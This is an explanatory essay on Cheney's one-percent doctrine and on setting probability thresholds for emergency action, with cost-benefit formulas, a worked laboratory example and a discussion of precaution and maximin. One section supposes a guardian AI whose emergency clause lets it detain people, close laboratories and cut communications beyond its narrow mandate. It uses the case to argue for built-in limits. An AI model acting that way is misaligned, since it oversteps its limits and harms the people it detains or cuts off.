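# The one-percent doctrine and how to set thresholds for emergency action against unlikely catastrophes

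## What Cheney said in 2001, and what an emergency trigger is

The one-percent doctrine is the rule that a government should respond to a one percent chance of a catastrophic attack as if the attack were certain. The journalist Ron Suskind attributed it to Dick Cheney, then US vice president, in *The One Percent Doctrine*, a 2006 book on American counter-terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Suskind, the rule came from a remark Cheney made in November 2001, on hearing that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met the leaders of al-Qaeda.

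Any state with emergency powers faces the problem behind that remark, because it must decide in advance what conditions allow officials to use them. If the conditions are strict, a rare catastrophe can happen before there is enough evidence to meet them, but if they are loose, almost any alarming report will meet them and officials will use emergency powers routinely.

### The meeting in Afghanistan

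The scientist at the centre of the affair was Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood. The White House fact sheet *Day 100 of the War on Terrorism* (2001) describes him as a former director of Pakistan's Khushab reactor, which makes enough plutonium for as many as two bombs a year. He left Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission in 1999. According to *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins, 2002), he wanted to help equip other Islamic nations with weapon-grade material, and he wrote a book linking revolutions and wars to sunspots. He and Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, an expert on nuclear fuels, founded a charity called Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN) for relief and development work in Taliban-run Afghanistan. Some of that work was genuine, and by May 2001 the charity had nearly finished a large flour mill.

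Mahmood met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in the summer of 2001, weeks before the September attacks. Accounts differ on many other details. TIME's introduction to *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, an excerpt from Suskind's book, places one scientist at a campfire in Kandahar with bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri. *The One Percent Doctrine*, a review of the same book in the South China Morning Post, mentions two scientists. Albright and Higgins, relying on what Pakistani officials told the Washington Post, write that Mahmood and Majeed met bin Laden, Zawahiri and two other al-Qaeda officials at a compound in Kabul over two or three days in August. Rediff (2008), reporting on a later book, also describes three days of talks with both scientists, but at the Taliban's headquarters in Kandahar. Some of these accounts may describe different meetings, since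 the White House wrote of repeated visits.

### The briefing and the quotation

In Suskind's account, the CIA's director, George Tenet, briefed Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, in the White House Situation Room. Two months had passed since the attacks and officials feared a second wave. Cheney called the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event" and said that the country had to deal with it in a way it had not yet defined. By the end of the briefing he had a definition. Suskind read the passage aloud in an interview, PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. If there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build or develop a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response." He added that the matter was not about analysis or "finding a preponderance of evidence". (Preponderance of evidence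 is the usual standard of proof in American civil courts: the claim must be more likely true than false.)

Cheney's words come from Suskind's book. No government document states the doctrine, and Suskind was not present when Cheney spoke. Suskind is a Pulitzer Prize winner with good sources, but the Columbia Journalism Review complained of "corny recreated conversation" in the published excerpt, even as it praised the revelations. Former officials also disputed other parts of the book, including how close an al-Qaeda cell had come to releasing gas in the New York subway.

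Suskind also did not always quote the line in the same form. In another interview, Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, he quoted Cheney as referring to a one percent chance that terrorists had received "WMDs", weapons of mass destruction. That makes the rule much broader, because the term covers chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, pointed out that the effects of these weapons differ greatly. A nuclear bomb can kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people, while about a dozen died when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

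The exact wording of what Cheney said is therefore uncertain. The position itself is clear enough to examine, whoever first put it into words.

### What the scientists had done

Pakistan had detained Mahmood and Majeed on 23 October 2001, at American request, so the inquiry was already under way when Tenet gave his briefing. Mahmood at first denied any nuclear cooperation. After the Taliban left Kabul, searchers at UTN's premises there found papers on basic nuclear physics and drawings that appeared to show how balloons could spread anthrax. The two men changed their story when faced with this evidence.

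*Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (Mowatt-Larssen, 2010), a chronology by a former CIA officer, gives the fullest version of the confession. Mahmood admitted discussing with bin Laden how al-Qaeda could build a nuclear device, and he drew a very rough sketch of one. He told bin Laden that a weapons programme would be too hard for the group because producing the nuclear material requires infrastructure costing billions. Bin Laden replied, "What if I already have it?" On 20 December 2001, Bush told reporters that UTN had given al-Qaeda information about nuclear weapons, and he froze the assets of the charity and three of its directors (*Remarks Announcing Action Against Terrorist Financial Support Networks*, 2001).

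The case never reached a court. Mahmood failed half a dozen lie-detector tests, which he blamed on poor health, and said he had only asked bin Laden for $3 million for development projects. Pakistani officials concluded that the two scientists had broken their oath of secrecy, but decided in January 2002 not to charge them, reportedly because a trial could embarrass the country and expose nuclear secrets. American investigators never found a definitive explanation. Albright and Higgins thought the evidence favoured the view that the men had passed on nuclear secrets or arranged for others to do so. UTN is still on the United Nations sanctions list. The UN last amended its entry in August 2026, according to a copy published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

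Bergen found no evidence that al-Qaeda's nuclear efforts "ever went beyond the talking stage". The main obstacle was getting enough nuclear material. The simplest bomb needs about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and all the known thefts between 1993 and 2006 came to just under eight. He put the chance of any terrorist group obtaining a nuclear device near zero for the foreseeable future.

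Whether one percent was a fair estimate depends on what "helping" means. The probability turned out to be close to 100 percent if helping includes a conversation about bomb design and a rough sketch. It was far lower if helping means bringing al-Qaeda within reach of a working weapon, and on Bergen's reading one percent was too high for that. Cheney's sentence can be read either way, and the two readings call for very different responses, so an official who hears "one percent" has to ask which event the estimate refers to.

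### The National Security Strategy of 2002

Ten months after the briefing, the Bush administration published a related argument. International law had long allowed a state to strike first against an imminent attack, and lawyers usually took "imminent" to mean something visible, such as an army massing at the border. *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002) held that this test no longer worked, because terrorists could hide their weapons and use them without warning. Nor would the threat of retaliation deter people who sought martyrdom and had no state to lose. The strategy argued that the larger the threat, the stronger the case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack."

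This resembles the one-percent doctrine, and the administration carried the reasoning into the Iraq war the following year. But the document addressed uncertainty about when and where an enemy will strike, which is narrower than the uncertainty in Cheney's remark about whether there is a plot at all. It also described a sliding scale, on which the case for action grows with the threat, and did not tell officials to treat a small chance as a certainty. It committed the administration to weighing the consequences, keeping force "measured", and not using it against every emerging threat.

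However, the chapter on weapons of mass destruction specifies no probability or minimum level of harm, so an official could not have used it to tell when the case for striking first was strong enough. In Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, critics warned that so broad a doctrine carried serious risks, noting that it covered "rogue states" with no demonstrated link to global terrorist groups.

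### The case for acting at one percent

Officials who feared a nuclear attack had serious reasons for wanting a rule like Cheney's. One was that a plot to carry one out may leave few traces until the weapon exists, so an official who waits for proof may not get it until the attack. Cheney made a version of this argument in a later PBS interview, *Cheney Reflects on Civil Liberties, Terror Fight, Bush Team in New Memoir*. Speaking of a militant who went on to lead al-Qaeda in Iraq, he asked whether it was better to catch such a man early in his career or wait until he had risen to the top.

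The events of 2001 gave this argument some support. Al-Qaeda did have a biological weapons project, though most of the world didn't know about it. Mowatt-Larssen records that Zawahiri recruited a Pakistani government biologist, Rauf Ahmed, in early 1999, and that Ahmed had completed a laboratory in Kandahar by August 2001. Pakistani authorities arrested him only that December, after his correspondence with Zawahiri turned up in Afghanistan. Official reassurances were also unreliable. When Tenet flew to Islamabad to press Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, about UTN, Musharraf's first response was that "men in caves can't do this." His best nuclear expert, A. Q. Khan, had assured him that UTN posed no danger, but Khan's own network was then supplying nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

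The size of the loss also matters. Dawn's *Al Qaeda desperate to acquire N-bomb*, an article on Tenet's 2007 memoir, reports his conviction that a mushroom cloud was where bin Laden's men "desperately want to go". Governments can get most policies partly wrong, learn from the failure and correct course, but they cannot reverse the destruction of a city. In The Christian Science Monitor's *One man's quest to keep nukes away from Al Qaeda*, Mowatt-Larssen said that most tasks tolerate partial success, but here "it's got to be a 100 percent success rate."

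The remark about a preponderance of evidence also has a good argument behind it. A standard of proof reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In civil cases, such as disputes over contracts and car accidents, courts ask only for more than an even chance, because a wrong verdict for either side is about equally bad. Neither standard was designed for a case in which one mistake could kill a hundred thousand people, so it would be wrong to require a better-than-even chance before even questioning Mahmood.

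### Two claims in one sentence

These reasons support acting on a low probability. How strong the action should be is a separate matter, and Cheney's sentence contains an answer to that as well. It makes two claims:

- The low-threshold claim: a small probability of a great catastrophe is enough reason to act.
- The full-response claim: once there is enough reason to act, the response should be as large as it would be if the catastrophe were certain.

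A person can accept either claim without the other. A doctor who orders a scan for a patient with a one percent chance of cancer accepts a low threshold, but would not operate on the same evidence. Civil courts accept full responses but set a higher threshold. A claimant who shows a 51 percent likelihood of being in the right usually receives the whole sum, not 51 percent of it. The full-response claim is thus less strange than it looks, but because the courts' threshold is above one half, most of the awards should go to people who deserve them. Cheney's threshold is one percent. If the officials' estimates are accurate, about ninety-nine of every hundred full responses to threats that just reach that threshold will be against threats that do not exist.

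One argument for the full-response claim is that half a response may achieve nothing. A search team that has time for only half of the buildings where a bomb might be may well miss it. But this applies only to particular choices, and there are usually many steps between inaction and war that do some good by themselves. In the scientists' case, the United States asked Pakistan to detain two men, had them questioned, sent its intelligence chief to Pakistan's president and froze a charity's money. It did not attack Pakistan. These steps were sensible in response to a suspicion, but they would have been a feeble response to certain knowledge that Pakistani scientists were building bin Laden a bomb. The government's actions in the case that produced the doctrine therefore fit the low-threshold claim much better than the full-response claim.

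The full-response claim also makes further investigation nearly pointless. If a one percent chance already brings the maximum response, the only evidence that can change the response is evidence that lowers the probability below one percent, and raising it to 40 percent makes no difference. Suskind recognized this when he wrote that the doctrine divided analysis from action. Jeremy Waldron, a critic of the rule, acknowledged its appeal in the London Review of Books (2008), calling it "liberating". Officials no longer have to spend their effort finding out whether something has happened before they act.

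Waldron worried more about what the claim permits. Some people would allow torture if they were certain that a prisoner could reveal the location of a nuclear bomb. Under Cheney's rule, they would have to allow it on the smallest significant chance that there is a bomb and that the prisoner knows where it is. The same goes for any other measure that certainty would justify.

Cheney may have meant only that agencies should investigate every such lead as fully as if it were real, much as police clear a building after a bomb threat that is probably a hoax. Few people would object to that. Suskind took the remark more broadly, as a standard of action that would frame the administration's responses for years. One reported sentence cannot settle which reading is right, but people usually mean the stronger one when they refer to the doctrine, and that reading needs an answer.

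### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is the stated condition that must hold before anyone may use an emergency power. It normally has a probability threshold, which is the lowest probability of the threat at which a given power becomes available, and a severity threshold, which is the least harm that counts as an emergency. In Cheney's rule, the probability threshold is one percent. The severity threshold in the book is al-Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon, but in Suskind's looser retelling it is terrorists getting any weapon of mass destruction, which covers thousands of lesser threats.

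The rule leaves out at least two things that a usable trigger needs. It does not specify what evidence the one percent must come from or who has to check it. Nor does it specify which powers the government may then use. The same one percent would permit a phone tap or an invasion, which is the full-response claim in another form.

Every trigger can fail in two ways. It can produce a false alarm, which is an emergency response to a threat that was not real, or it can miss a catastrophe by not setting off a response to a real threat in time. Waldron describes a false alarm from 2003, when soldiers flooded Grand Central Station in New York because the authorities suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of targets inside digital pictures. The suspicion turned out to be almost baseless. With the same evidence, a lower probability threshold means fewer missed catastrophes but more false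 alarms. Only better evidence can reduce both. False alarms also harm people, though defenders of the doctrine tend to speak as if only missed catastrophes count, which is understandable when the threat is a nuclear weapon in a city. A rule that ignores false alarms gives no reason to set the threshold at one percent rather than one in a thousand or one in a million.

### Why a guardian AI raises the same problem

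The hardest version of the problem involves a guardian AI, a hypothetical system with a mandate to enforce a minimal set of common rules and, in an emergency, to use powers beyond its usual ones. Suppose the rules forbid little more than mass killing and building weapons for it. In normal times the system watches for violations, warns people and blocks forbidden acts, and everyone is otherwise free to live as they like. People who agree on little else might accept such a system because its mandate is so narrow.

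The guardian would still need an emergency clause. If it had to wait for proof, it could watch a group assemble a weapon and be unable to act until too late, failing at the one task that justified building it. So its designers would have the same reason as Cheney to set a low probability threshold. Suppose they also adopt the full-response claim. A university virus laboratory, a chemical plant and a political movement with a violent fringe all have some chance of causing a disaster, though for most such places and groups it is far below one percent. But a system that watches millions of them will find some that reach the threshold on almost any day. It could then do whatever would be justified if catastrophe were certain, such as closing the laboratory, cutting off communications or detaining the people involved. Its written mandate would still be narrow, but in practice the emergency clause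 would override those limits.

Human officials rarely follow a rule like Cheney's literally. In 2001 the Americans needed Pakistan's cooperation, war with a nuclear-armed state was unthinkable to nearly everyone, and nobody proposed treating Pakistan as though the one percent chance were a certainty. The doctrine contained none of these restraints, which came from the circumstances and the good sense of the people applying it. A guardian AI that applied its clause literally would have no such restraints unless its designers had built them in, so the limits have to be part of the trigger from the start.

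## Calculating the probability at which a response is worth its cost

In economics and law, the standard way to calculate a probability threshold is to compare the cost of a response with the harm it can be expected to prevent. The calculation takes only school algebra and gives a different threshold for each response, some of them far below one percent.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a threat has a probability p of being real and will cause a loss L if it is. Its expected loss is p × L. Few responses remove a danger completely, so let e be the share of the loss that a response prevents. On average the response then saves p × e × L. It costs C, whether or not the threat is real. It is worth taking when the saving is larger than the cost:

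p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the break-even probability:

p > C / (e × L)

A flood would cost a hypothetical town $200 million. A temporary barrier costs $1 million and would prevent half the damage, so the break-even probability is $1 million divided by $100 million, or one percent. The town should buy the barrier if the chance of a flood this year is 3 percent, because it would save $3 million on average, but not if the chance is half a percent, because it would save only $500,000. If the barrier prevented only a quarter of the damage, the break-even probability would double to 2 percent.

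Thresholds calculated this way can also be high. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) applies the formula to companies that buy information about hackers. In its example of a financial firm, a service that cuts the expected loss by 20 percent pays for itself only if the yearly chance of a serious incident is above 34.4 percent.

The same threshold follows from comparing the two mistakes an official can make. A false alarm wastes the cost of the response, $1 million for the town. A miss costs the town $99 million, which is the $100 million the barrier would have saved minus the $1 million the town did not spend. Acting is right when the probability of a real threat times the cost of a miss exceeds the probability of no threat times the cost of a false alarm. At one percent, the odds against the threat are 99 to 1, so the two products are equal only if a miss is 99 times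 as bad as a false alarm.

Using a one-percent threshold for every response assumes that missing a real threat is 99 times as bad as responding needlessly, whether the response is a phone tap or an invasion. The ratio cannot be the same for both, because a needless invasion is so much worse than a needless phone tap. Risk analysts call a missed threat a false negative and a needless response a false positive. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) gives a catastrophic surprise attack as an example of the first and a needless war as an example of the second. The attack could be 99 times as bad as the war, but anyone who sets the threshold for war at one percent has to argue that it is.

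### From a sunken barge to counter-terrorism

The best-known early statement of this reasoning comes from an American negligence case. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller pierced the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody knew it was leaking, and it sank. The court had to decide whether his absence put the barge's owner partly at fault.

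In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) made a barge owner's liability depend on the probability P that the barge would break away, the injury L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. This is the break-even formula for a precaution that works perfectly (e = 1).

Learned Hand, the judge, put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that an accident was fairly likely because tugs were constantly moving barges in a hurry around a crowded wartime harbour during the short January days. He counted the attendant's loss of freedom as part of the burden, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner had not, and so had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

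Richard Posner applied the idea to catastrophes in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. The University of Chicago Law School's *Law School Mourns the Passing of Richard A. Posner* (2026) calls him a pioneer of law and economics, the field that applies economic theory to legal rules. In the book, he often ran the calculation backwards, dividing a government's yearly spending on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. If the real probability is much higher, the government is spending too little.

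*What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, Reason's report on Posner's talk about his book, includes his figures for a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans. He put the loss at $1 quadrillion and federal spending on prevention at $2 billion a year, which implies a probability of 1 in 500,000. He thought the true probability was much higher. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) reports Posner's calculation that the roughly $4 million a year then spent on asteroid danger implied a 1 in 800 million chance of a strike that kills 1.5 billion people. Scientists put the chance at about 1 in 250,000.

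There are two good objections to this shortcut. The first is that the answer depends on which spending counts. The writer in Reason pointed out that intelligence work, military operations and ordinary medical research also protect people against biological attack, and guessed that including them would raise the implied probability to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The second objection, Parson's, is more fundamental. Posner compared the spending with the whole loss and left out how much of the loss the spending could prevent, which is e in the formula above. If nobody could do anything about asteroids, the right amount to spend on stopping them would be zero, however likely a strike was.

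John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, a specialist in infrastructure risk, put it back in. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, examined the $75 billion a year that American governments had added to domestic security spending since 2001. They assumed that this money prevented 45 percent of the losses from terrorism, which they considered generous. A successful car bomb in Times Square, like the one that failed in 2010, might have cost $100 million. Dividing $75 billion by 45 percent of $100 million gives 1,667. The spending would break even only if, without it, terrorists would have carried out 1,667 such attacks every year, more than four a day. (The result can exceed one because it is a yearly rate rather than the probability of a single event. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, makes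 the related point that yearly costs must be set against yearly expected losses. A tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century counts as 2,500 deaths a year.)

For a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station in New York that causes $5 trillion in losses, the break-even rate is one attack every thirty years, or about 3 percent a year. A one percent annual chance of such an attack would therefore not have justified the extra spending, which by these estimates would have exceeded its expected benefits by about $53 billion a year.

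This result covers the whole package, most of which had little to do with nuclear weapons. Mueller and Stewart say that people who fear a nuclear attack should spend money on preventing one. Single measures can be much more cost-effective. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, calculate that the FBI's $3 billion counter-terrorism budget would pay for itself if it reduced the damage of one attack like those of 11 September by 90 percent every sixty years. They also think that hardened cockpit doors are worth their cost. Nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without the spending, so the 45 percent is a guess. But the result for small attacks does not depend much on it, because the break-even rate would still be 750 a year if the money had stopped every attack.

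Cost-benefit analysis can also favor precaution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and conclude that the United States spends far too little on preventing them. They propose measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that these would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction would save about 180,000 American lives on average. Using a low official value of $7 million per life and a steep discount for the delay, they put the benefit at $646 billion.

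### The laboratory example

Officials with emergency powers usually have to choose between mild and drastic responses, a choice that none of these cases includes. In a hypothetical case that does, a government receives a signal that a laboratory may be making a pandemic pathogen. If it is and nobody acts, 1,000,000 people will die. The government can inspect the laboratory, seize it, or lock down the surrounding region. The table gives the cost of each response as an equivalent number of deaths, so that costs and benefits are in the same unit.

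| Response | Cost in deaths | Share of loss prevented | Break-even against doing nothing | Break-even against the next milder response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 | 50% | 0.0002% (1 in 500,000) | – |
| Seizure | 100 | 90% | 0.011% (1 in 9,000) | 0.025% (about 1 in 4,000) |
| Regional lockdown | 20,000 | 95% | 2.1% | 39.8% |

The fourth column applies the formula as it stands. Lockdown, for example, costs 20,000 and would prevent 950,000 deaths, so its threshold is 20,000 divided by 950,000, or 2.1 percent.

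The choice between responses should be based on the last column. Suppose the probability is 5 percent. Lockdown saves 47,500 lives on average and loses 20,000, for a net gain of 27,500, so it is much better than doing nothing. But seizure saves 45,000 and loses only 100, for a net gain of 44,900. Lockdown passes the break-even test, but choosing it over seizure would mean 17,400 fewer lives saved on net.

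The right comparison is between what lockdown adds and what it adds to the cost. If the threat is real, lockdown saves 50,000 more people than seizure does. It costs 19,900 more. Dividing the second number by the first gives 39.8 percent, which is the incremental break-even. The general formula is the difference in cost divided by the difference in loss prevented:

p > (C₂ − C₁) / ((e₂ − e₁) × L)

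The subscript 1 marks the milder response and 2 the harsher one. Seizure costs 99 more than inspection and prevents 400,000 more in losses, so the threshold probability is 99/400,000, or about 0.025 percent.

Lawyers have run into the same difficulty with Hand's formula. Parson notes that Hand never made clear whether he meant the total cost and benefit of precautions or the cost and benefit of a little more precaution. Posner argued in 1972 that the rule leads people to take the right amount of care if they apply it to each further step. In the laboratory example, an official who compares each response only with doing nothing will think lockdown acceptable at any probability above 2.1 percent, even though seizure is the better response between 2.1 and 39.8 percent.

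With these figures, the government should do nothing if the chance is below 1 in 500,000, inspect the laboratory if the chance is between 1 in 500,000 and about 1 in 4,000, and seize the laboratory if the chance is between about 1 in 4,000 and 39.8 percent. It should lock down the region only if the chance is higher than that.

### Treating one percent as certainty

Suppose the true probability is one percent. The next table gives the average number of lives each response saves, minus its cost, first at that probability and then as calculated by an official who follows Cheney's rule and treats the threat as certain.

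| Response | Net lives saved at 1% | Net lives saved if the threat were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 4,999 | 499,999 |
| Seizure | 8,900 | 899,900 |
| Regional lockdown | −10,500 | 930,000 |

At a one percent probability, seizure is the best choice and lockdown is worse than doing nothing. Lockdown would be best if the threat were certain, so an official who treats a one percent chance as a certainty would wrongly order it.

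Of a hundred such signals, one is real. If the government ignores them all, a million people die. If it seizes every laboratory, the seizures do as much harm as 10,000 deaths and the real pathogen still kills 100,000 people, for a total of 110,000. If it locks down a region every time, the lockdowns do as much harm as two million deaths, twice the toll of doing nothing, and the pathogen kills another 50,000 people.

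One percent is about forty times the probability needed to justify seizure, so Cheney's claim that the government should act at a low threshold holds up. His claim that it should respond in full does not, because one percent is only about a fortieth of the probability needed to justify lockdown. The economist Gernot Wagner makes both points in *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters*, arguing that Cheney was wrong to equate one percent with certainty but would have been just as wrong to treat it as zero.

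The doctrine would give the right answer with some other figures. If lockdown caused no more than 600 deaths, it would be at least as good as seizure at one percent. The doctrine would also be right if the pathogen could kill 100 million people rather than one million and the harm from each response stayed the same, because the incremental break-even would then fall to 0.4 percent. (Stakes that can grow without limit create a separate problem, since a large enough loss will justify any response at any probability.) But an official can identify such cases only by doing the calculation with the actual probability, a step the doctrine omits.

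### Seizing a laboratory on a chance of one in 4,000

The calculation also justifies seizing a laboratory on a chance of about 1 in 4,000, far below Cheney's one percent, which critics of the doctrine may not like. If the estimates are accurate, a government that acts at that threshold will seize 3,999 harmless laboratories for every dangerous one. If the only alternative were to do nothing, a chance of 1 in 9,000 would be enough to justify a seizure.

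A low threshold can be reasonable. The mathematician John Allen Paulos is scathing about the doctrine, but he accepts in *Who's Counting* (2006) that a probability below one percent can justify some actions. Doctors routinely vaccinate people whose chance of catching the disease is much lower than that. Paulos objects to a low threshold for military action because the consequences of such action are "so terrible and irrevocable". In the formula, C is tiny for a vaccination and huge for a war.

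A seizure falls somewhere between the two. Armed officers enter a workplace, scientists lose years of research, and some of them may never clear their names. If a cost equal to 100 deaths seems too low, the threshold should be higher. At a cost of 1,000 deaths, it rises to about 1 in 400, which is still well below one percent. Across 4,000 signals at the original cost, seizing every laboratory saves about 500,000 lives after costs, only slightly more than the 496,000 saved by inspecting every one. The example also leaves out the evidence an inspection produces. A government that inspected first and seized only the laboratories where it found something suspicious could get much of the benefit of seizure while leaving most of the harmless ones alone.

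That makes the result less alarming in practice, but the calculation leaves out people's rights. Someone could still think it wrong to seize the property of 3,999 innocent groups to stop one guilty one, whatever the total.

### What the calculation assumes

To compare the harm of a lockdown with that of a pandemic, someone has to decide how many deaths are as bad as a month of confinement, a closed business or a wrongful accusation. Governments already make such conversions. Shulman and Thornley describe how American agencies ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, or infer it from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. If people will each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, ten thousand of them will together pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure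 for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

These methods are reasonable for road safety but much less reliable for emergency powers, because few people have had to put a value on avoiding a lockdown. If two estimates of a lockdown's harm differ tenfold, the resulting thresholds differ by about as much. If the harm were equivalent to 2,000 deaths rather than 20,000, lockdown would become a better choice than seizure at a probability of 3.8 percent. Analysts can also choose a conversion rate too freely. Posner cut the value of a life a hundredfold when the chance of death was below one in a million, and Parson found none of Posner's three reasons for doing so "remotely persuasive".

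The cost of a response must also include the new dangers it creates. Stern and Wiener argue that any action against one risk introduces others, and that governments check for this much more carefully when they regulate pollution than when they fight terrorists. For example, longer airport security queues led some Americans to drive rather than fly, and driving is more dangerous. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate of 500 or more extra road deaths a year. By their count, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide, outside war zones, in the years after 2001.

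A raid on a laboratory could do greater harm by releasing a pathogen that was safely contained. Suppose a raid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. That adds 100 expected deaths, which doubles the raid's expected harm and raises the threshold for choosing a raid over an inspection from about 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

Costs can also build up across threats. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) shows that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when a society faces several possible catastrophes at once, even if averting each one would be worthwhile on its own. A government that pays for every precaution that passes a cost-benefit test on its own may find that together they cost more than it can bear.

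Using the formula requires an estimate of the threat's actual probability to compare with the break-even probability. A rough estimate will do if it is clearly on one side of the threshold. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates how deadly biological catastrophes would have to be to outweigh the benefits of scientific progress. The break-even point is a loss of 0.16 percent of humanity in an average year, equivalent to a disaster that kills half of all people every 320 years. Specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) gave estimates that differed about eighteenfold, but even the specialists' higher figure was a quarter of the break-even value, so the disagreement did not affect the conclusion.

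Posner's conclusion about whether an American particle collider was worth building depended entirely on the probability he used for a catastrophe. He priced the remote risk that the collider might set off a reaction that destroys the Earth at $500 million over the machine's lifetime, enough to turn a net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million. He chose his probability, 1 in 10 million a year, from between the estimates of two teams of physicists. Parson pointed out that with the lower of those estimates, 1 in 500 million, the risk came to only $10 million, which made the collider worth building.

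Posner himself seems to have come to doubt that such numbers are always available. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself again*, complained that when a reader of an online discussion asked Posner to compare terrorism with car accidents, Posner dropped the cost-benefit methods that had made him famous and treated radical uncertainty as beyond probabilistic analysis. But an official who receives the first report about a suspicious laboratory may have no better basis for estimating the probability at 1 in 100 than at 1 in 10,000. With the figures used here, the official should seize the laboratory if the probability is 1 in 100 and inspect it if the probability is 1 in 10,000.

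## Choosing a rule when the probability is unknown

Economists distinguish risk, where a decision-maker knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where nobody does. The American economist Frank Knight made this distinction in 1921. A car insurer faces risk, because it can count millions of past accidents. The officials who met in November 2001 faced uncertainty, because they had no record of scientists helping terrorists work towards a bomb. An official with a first report about a suspicious laboratory also faces uncertainty. The break-even formula was designed for risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds a third condition, ignorance, in which people cannot list the possible outcomes.

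Many governments have responded to uncertainty with a precautionary principle, meaning any rule that calls for protective action before anyone has shown that serious harm is likely. Asbestos is the usual example of the danger of waiting. By the time regulators had proof that it caused lung disease, they could no longer prevent much of the damage. At the Rio conference of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Six years later, scientists, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that the Rio wording only removes one excuse for inaction. A government can still comply while doing nothing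 if it gives a different reason.

Neither text would help an official choose between inspecting a laboratory and locking down a region. The official would need a decision rule, and philosophers and lawyers have proposed several.

### Why cost-benefit arithmetic can fail

Defenders of precaution have two main complaints about the arithmetic. The first is that analysts tend to leave out what they cannot measure. In *Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Farber (2012) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental reviews of nuclear facilities because it could not quantify the risk. In practice, the commission treated the threat as if its probability were zero.

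The other complaint concerns extreme events. Human heights follow a bell curve, on which extreme values become rare so quickly that nobody is ten times as tall as average. Some other quantities have a fat tail, meaning that probability falls much more slowly as size increases. An event ten times as large might be only a hundred times less likely. The largest events then account for much of the total danger, but the data include few or none of them. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that the problem remains even if the real tail is thin, because someone with limited data cannot be sure of that and has to allow for a fat one.

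Many economists reply that an official can always form a personal estimate, as a bookmaker does for a one-time election. The estimate doesn't have to be precise. With the figures in the laboratory example, seizure is the best response at any probability from about 1 in 4,000 to 39.8 percent, so an official who can say only that the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5 knows enough to act. An official needs a special rule for uncertainty only when the plausible range crosses a threshold, because the calculation then doesn't identify a single best response. This happens, for example, when the official cannot choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

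### Maximin

The simplest such rule is maximin, short for "maximize the minimum". The decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table shows maximin applied to the laboratory example. Each figure is the harm the response causes plus the deaths it fails to prevent, measured in deaths or their equivalent.

| Response | Harm if the signal is false | Harm if the threat is real |
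|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Inspection | 1 | 500,001 |
| Seizure | 100 | 100,100 |
| Regional lockdown | 20,000 | 70,000 |

Every response does worst when the threat is real, and lockdown has the lowest figure in that column, so maximin selects lockdown. The rule is attractive because it requires no probabilities, and the official only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst. It also guarantees that the harm will not exceed 70,000.

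The trouble with maximin is that it ignores how likely the threat is, so the official would order the same lockdown on an anonymous letter as on a captured laboratory notebook. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two options, one worth 7 or 6 depending on circumstances and the other worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of yielding 15. Cheney's rule leads to the same choice as maximin in the laboratory example, because an official who treats the threat as certain looks only at the last column.

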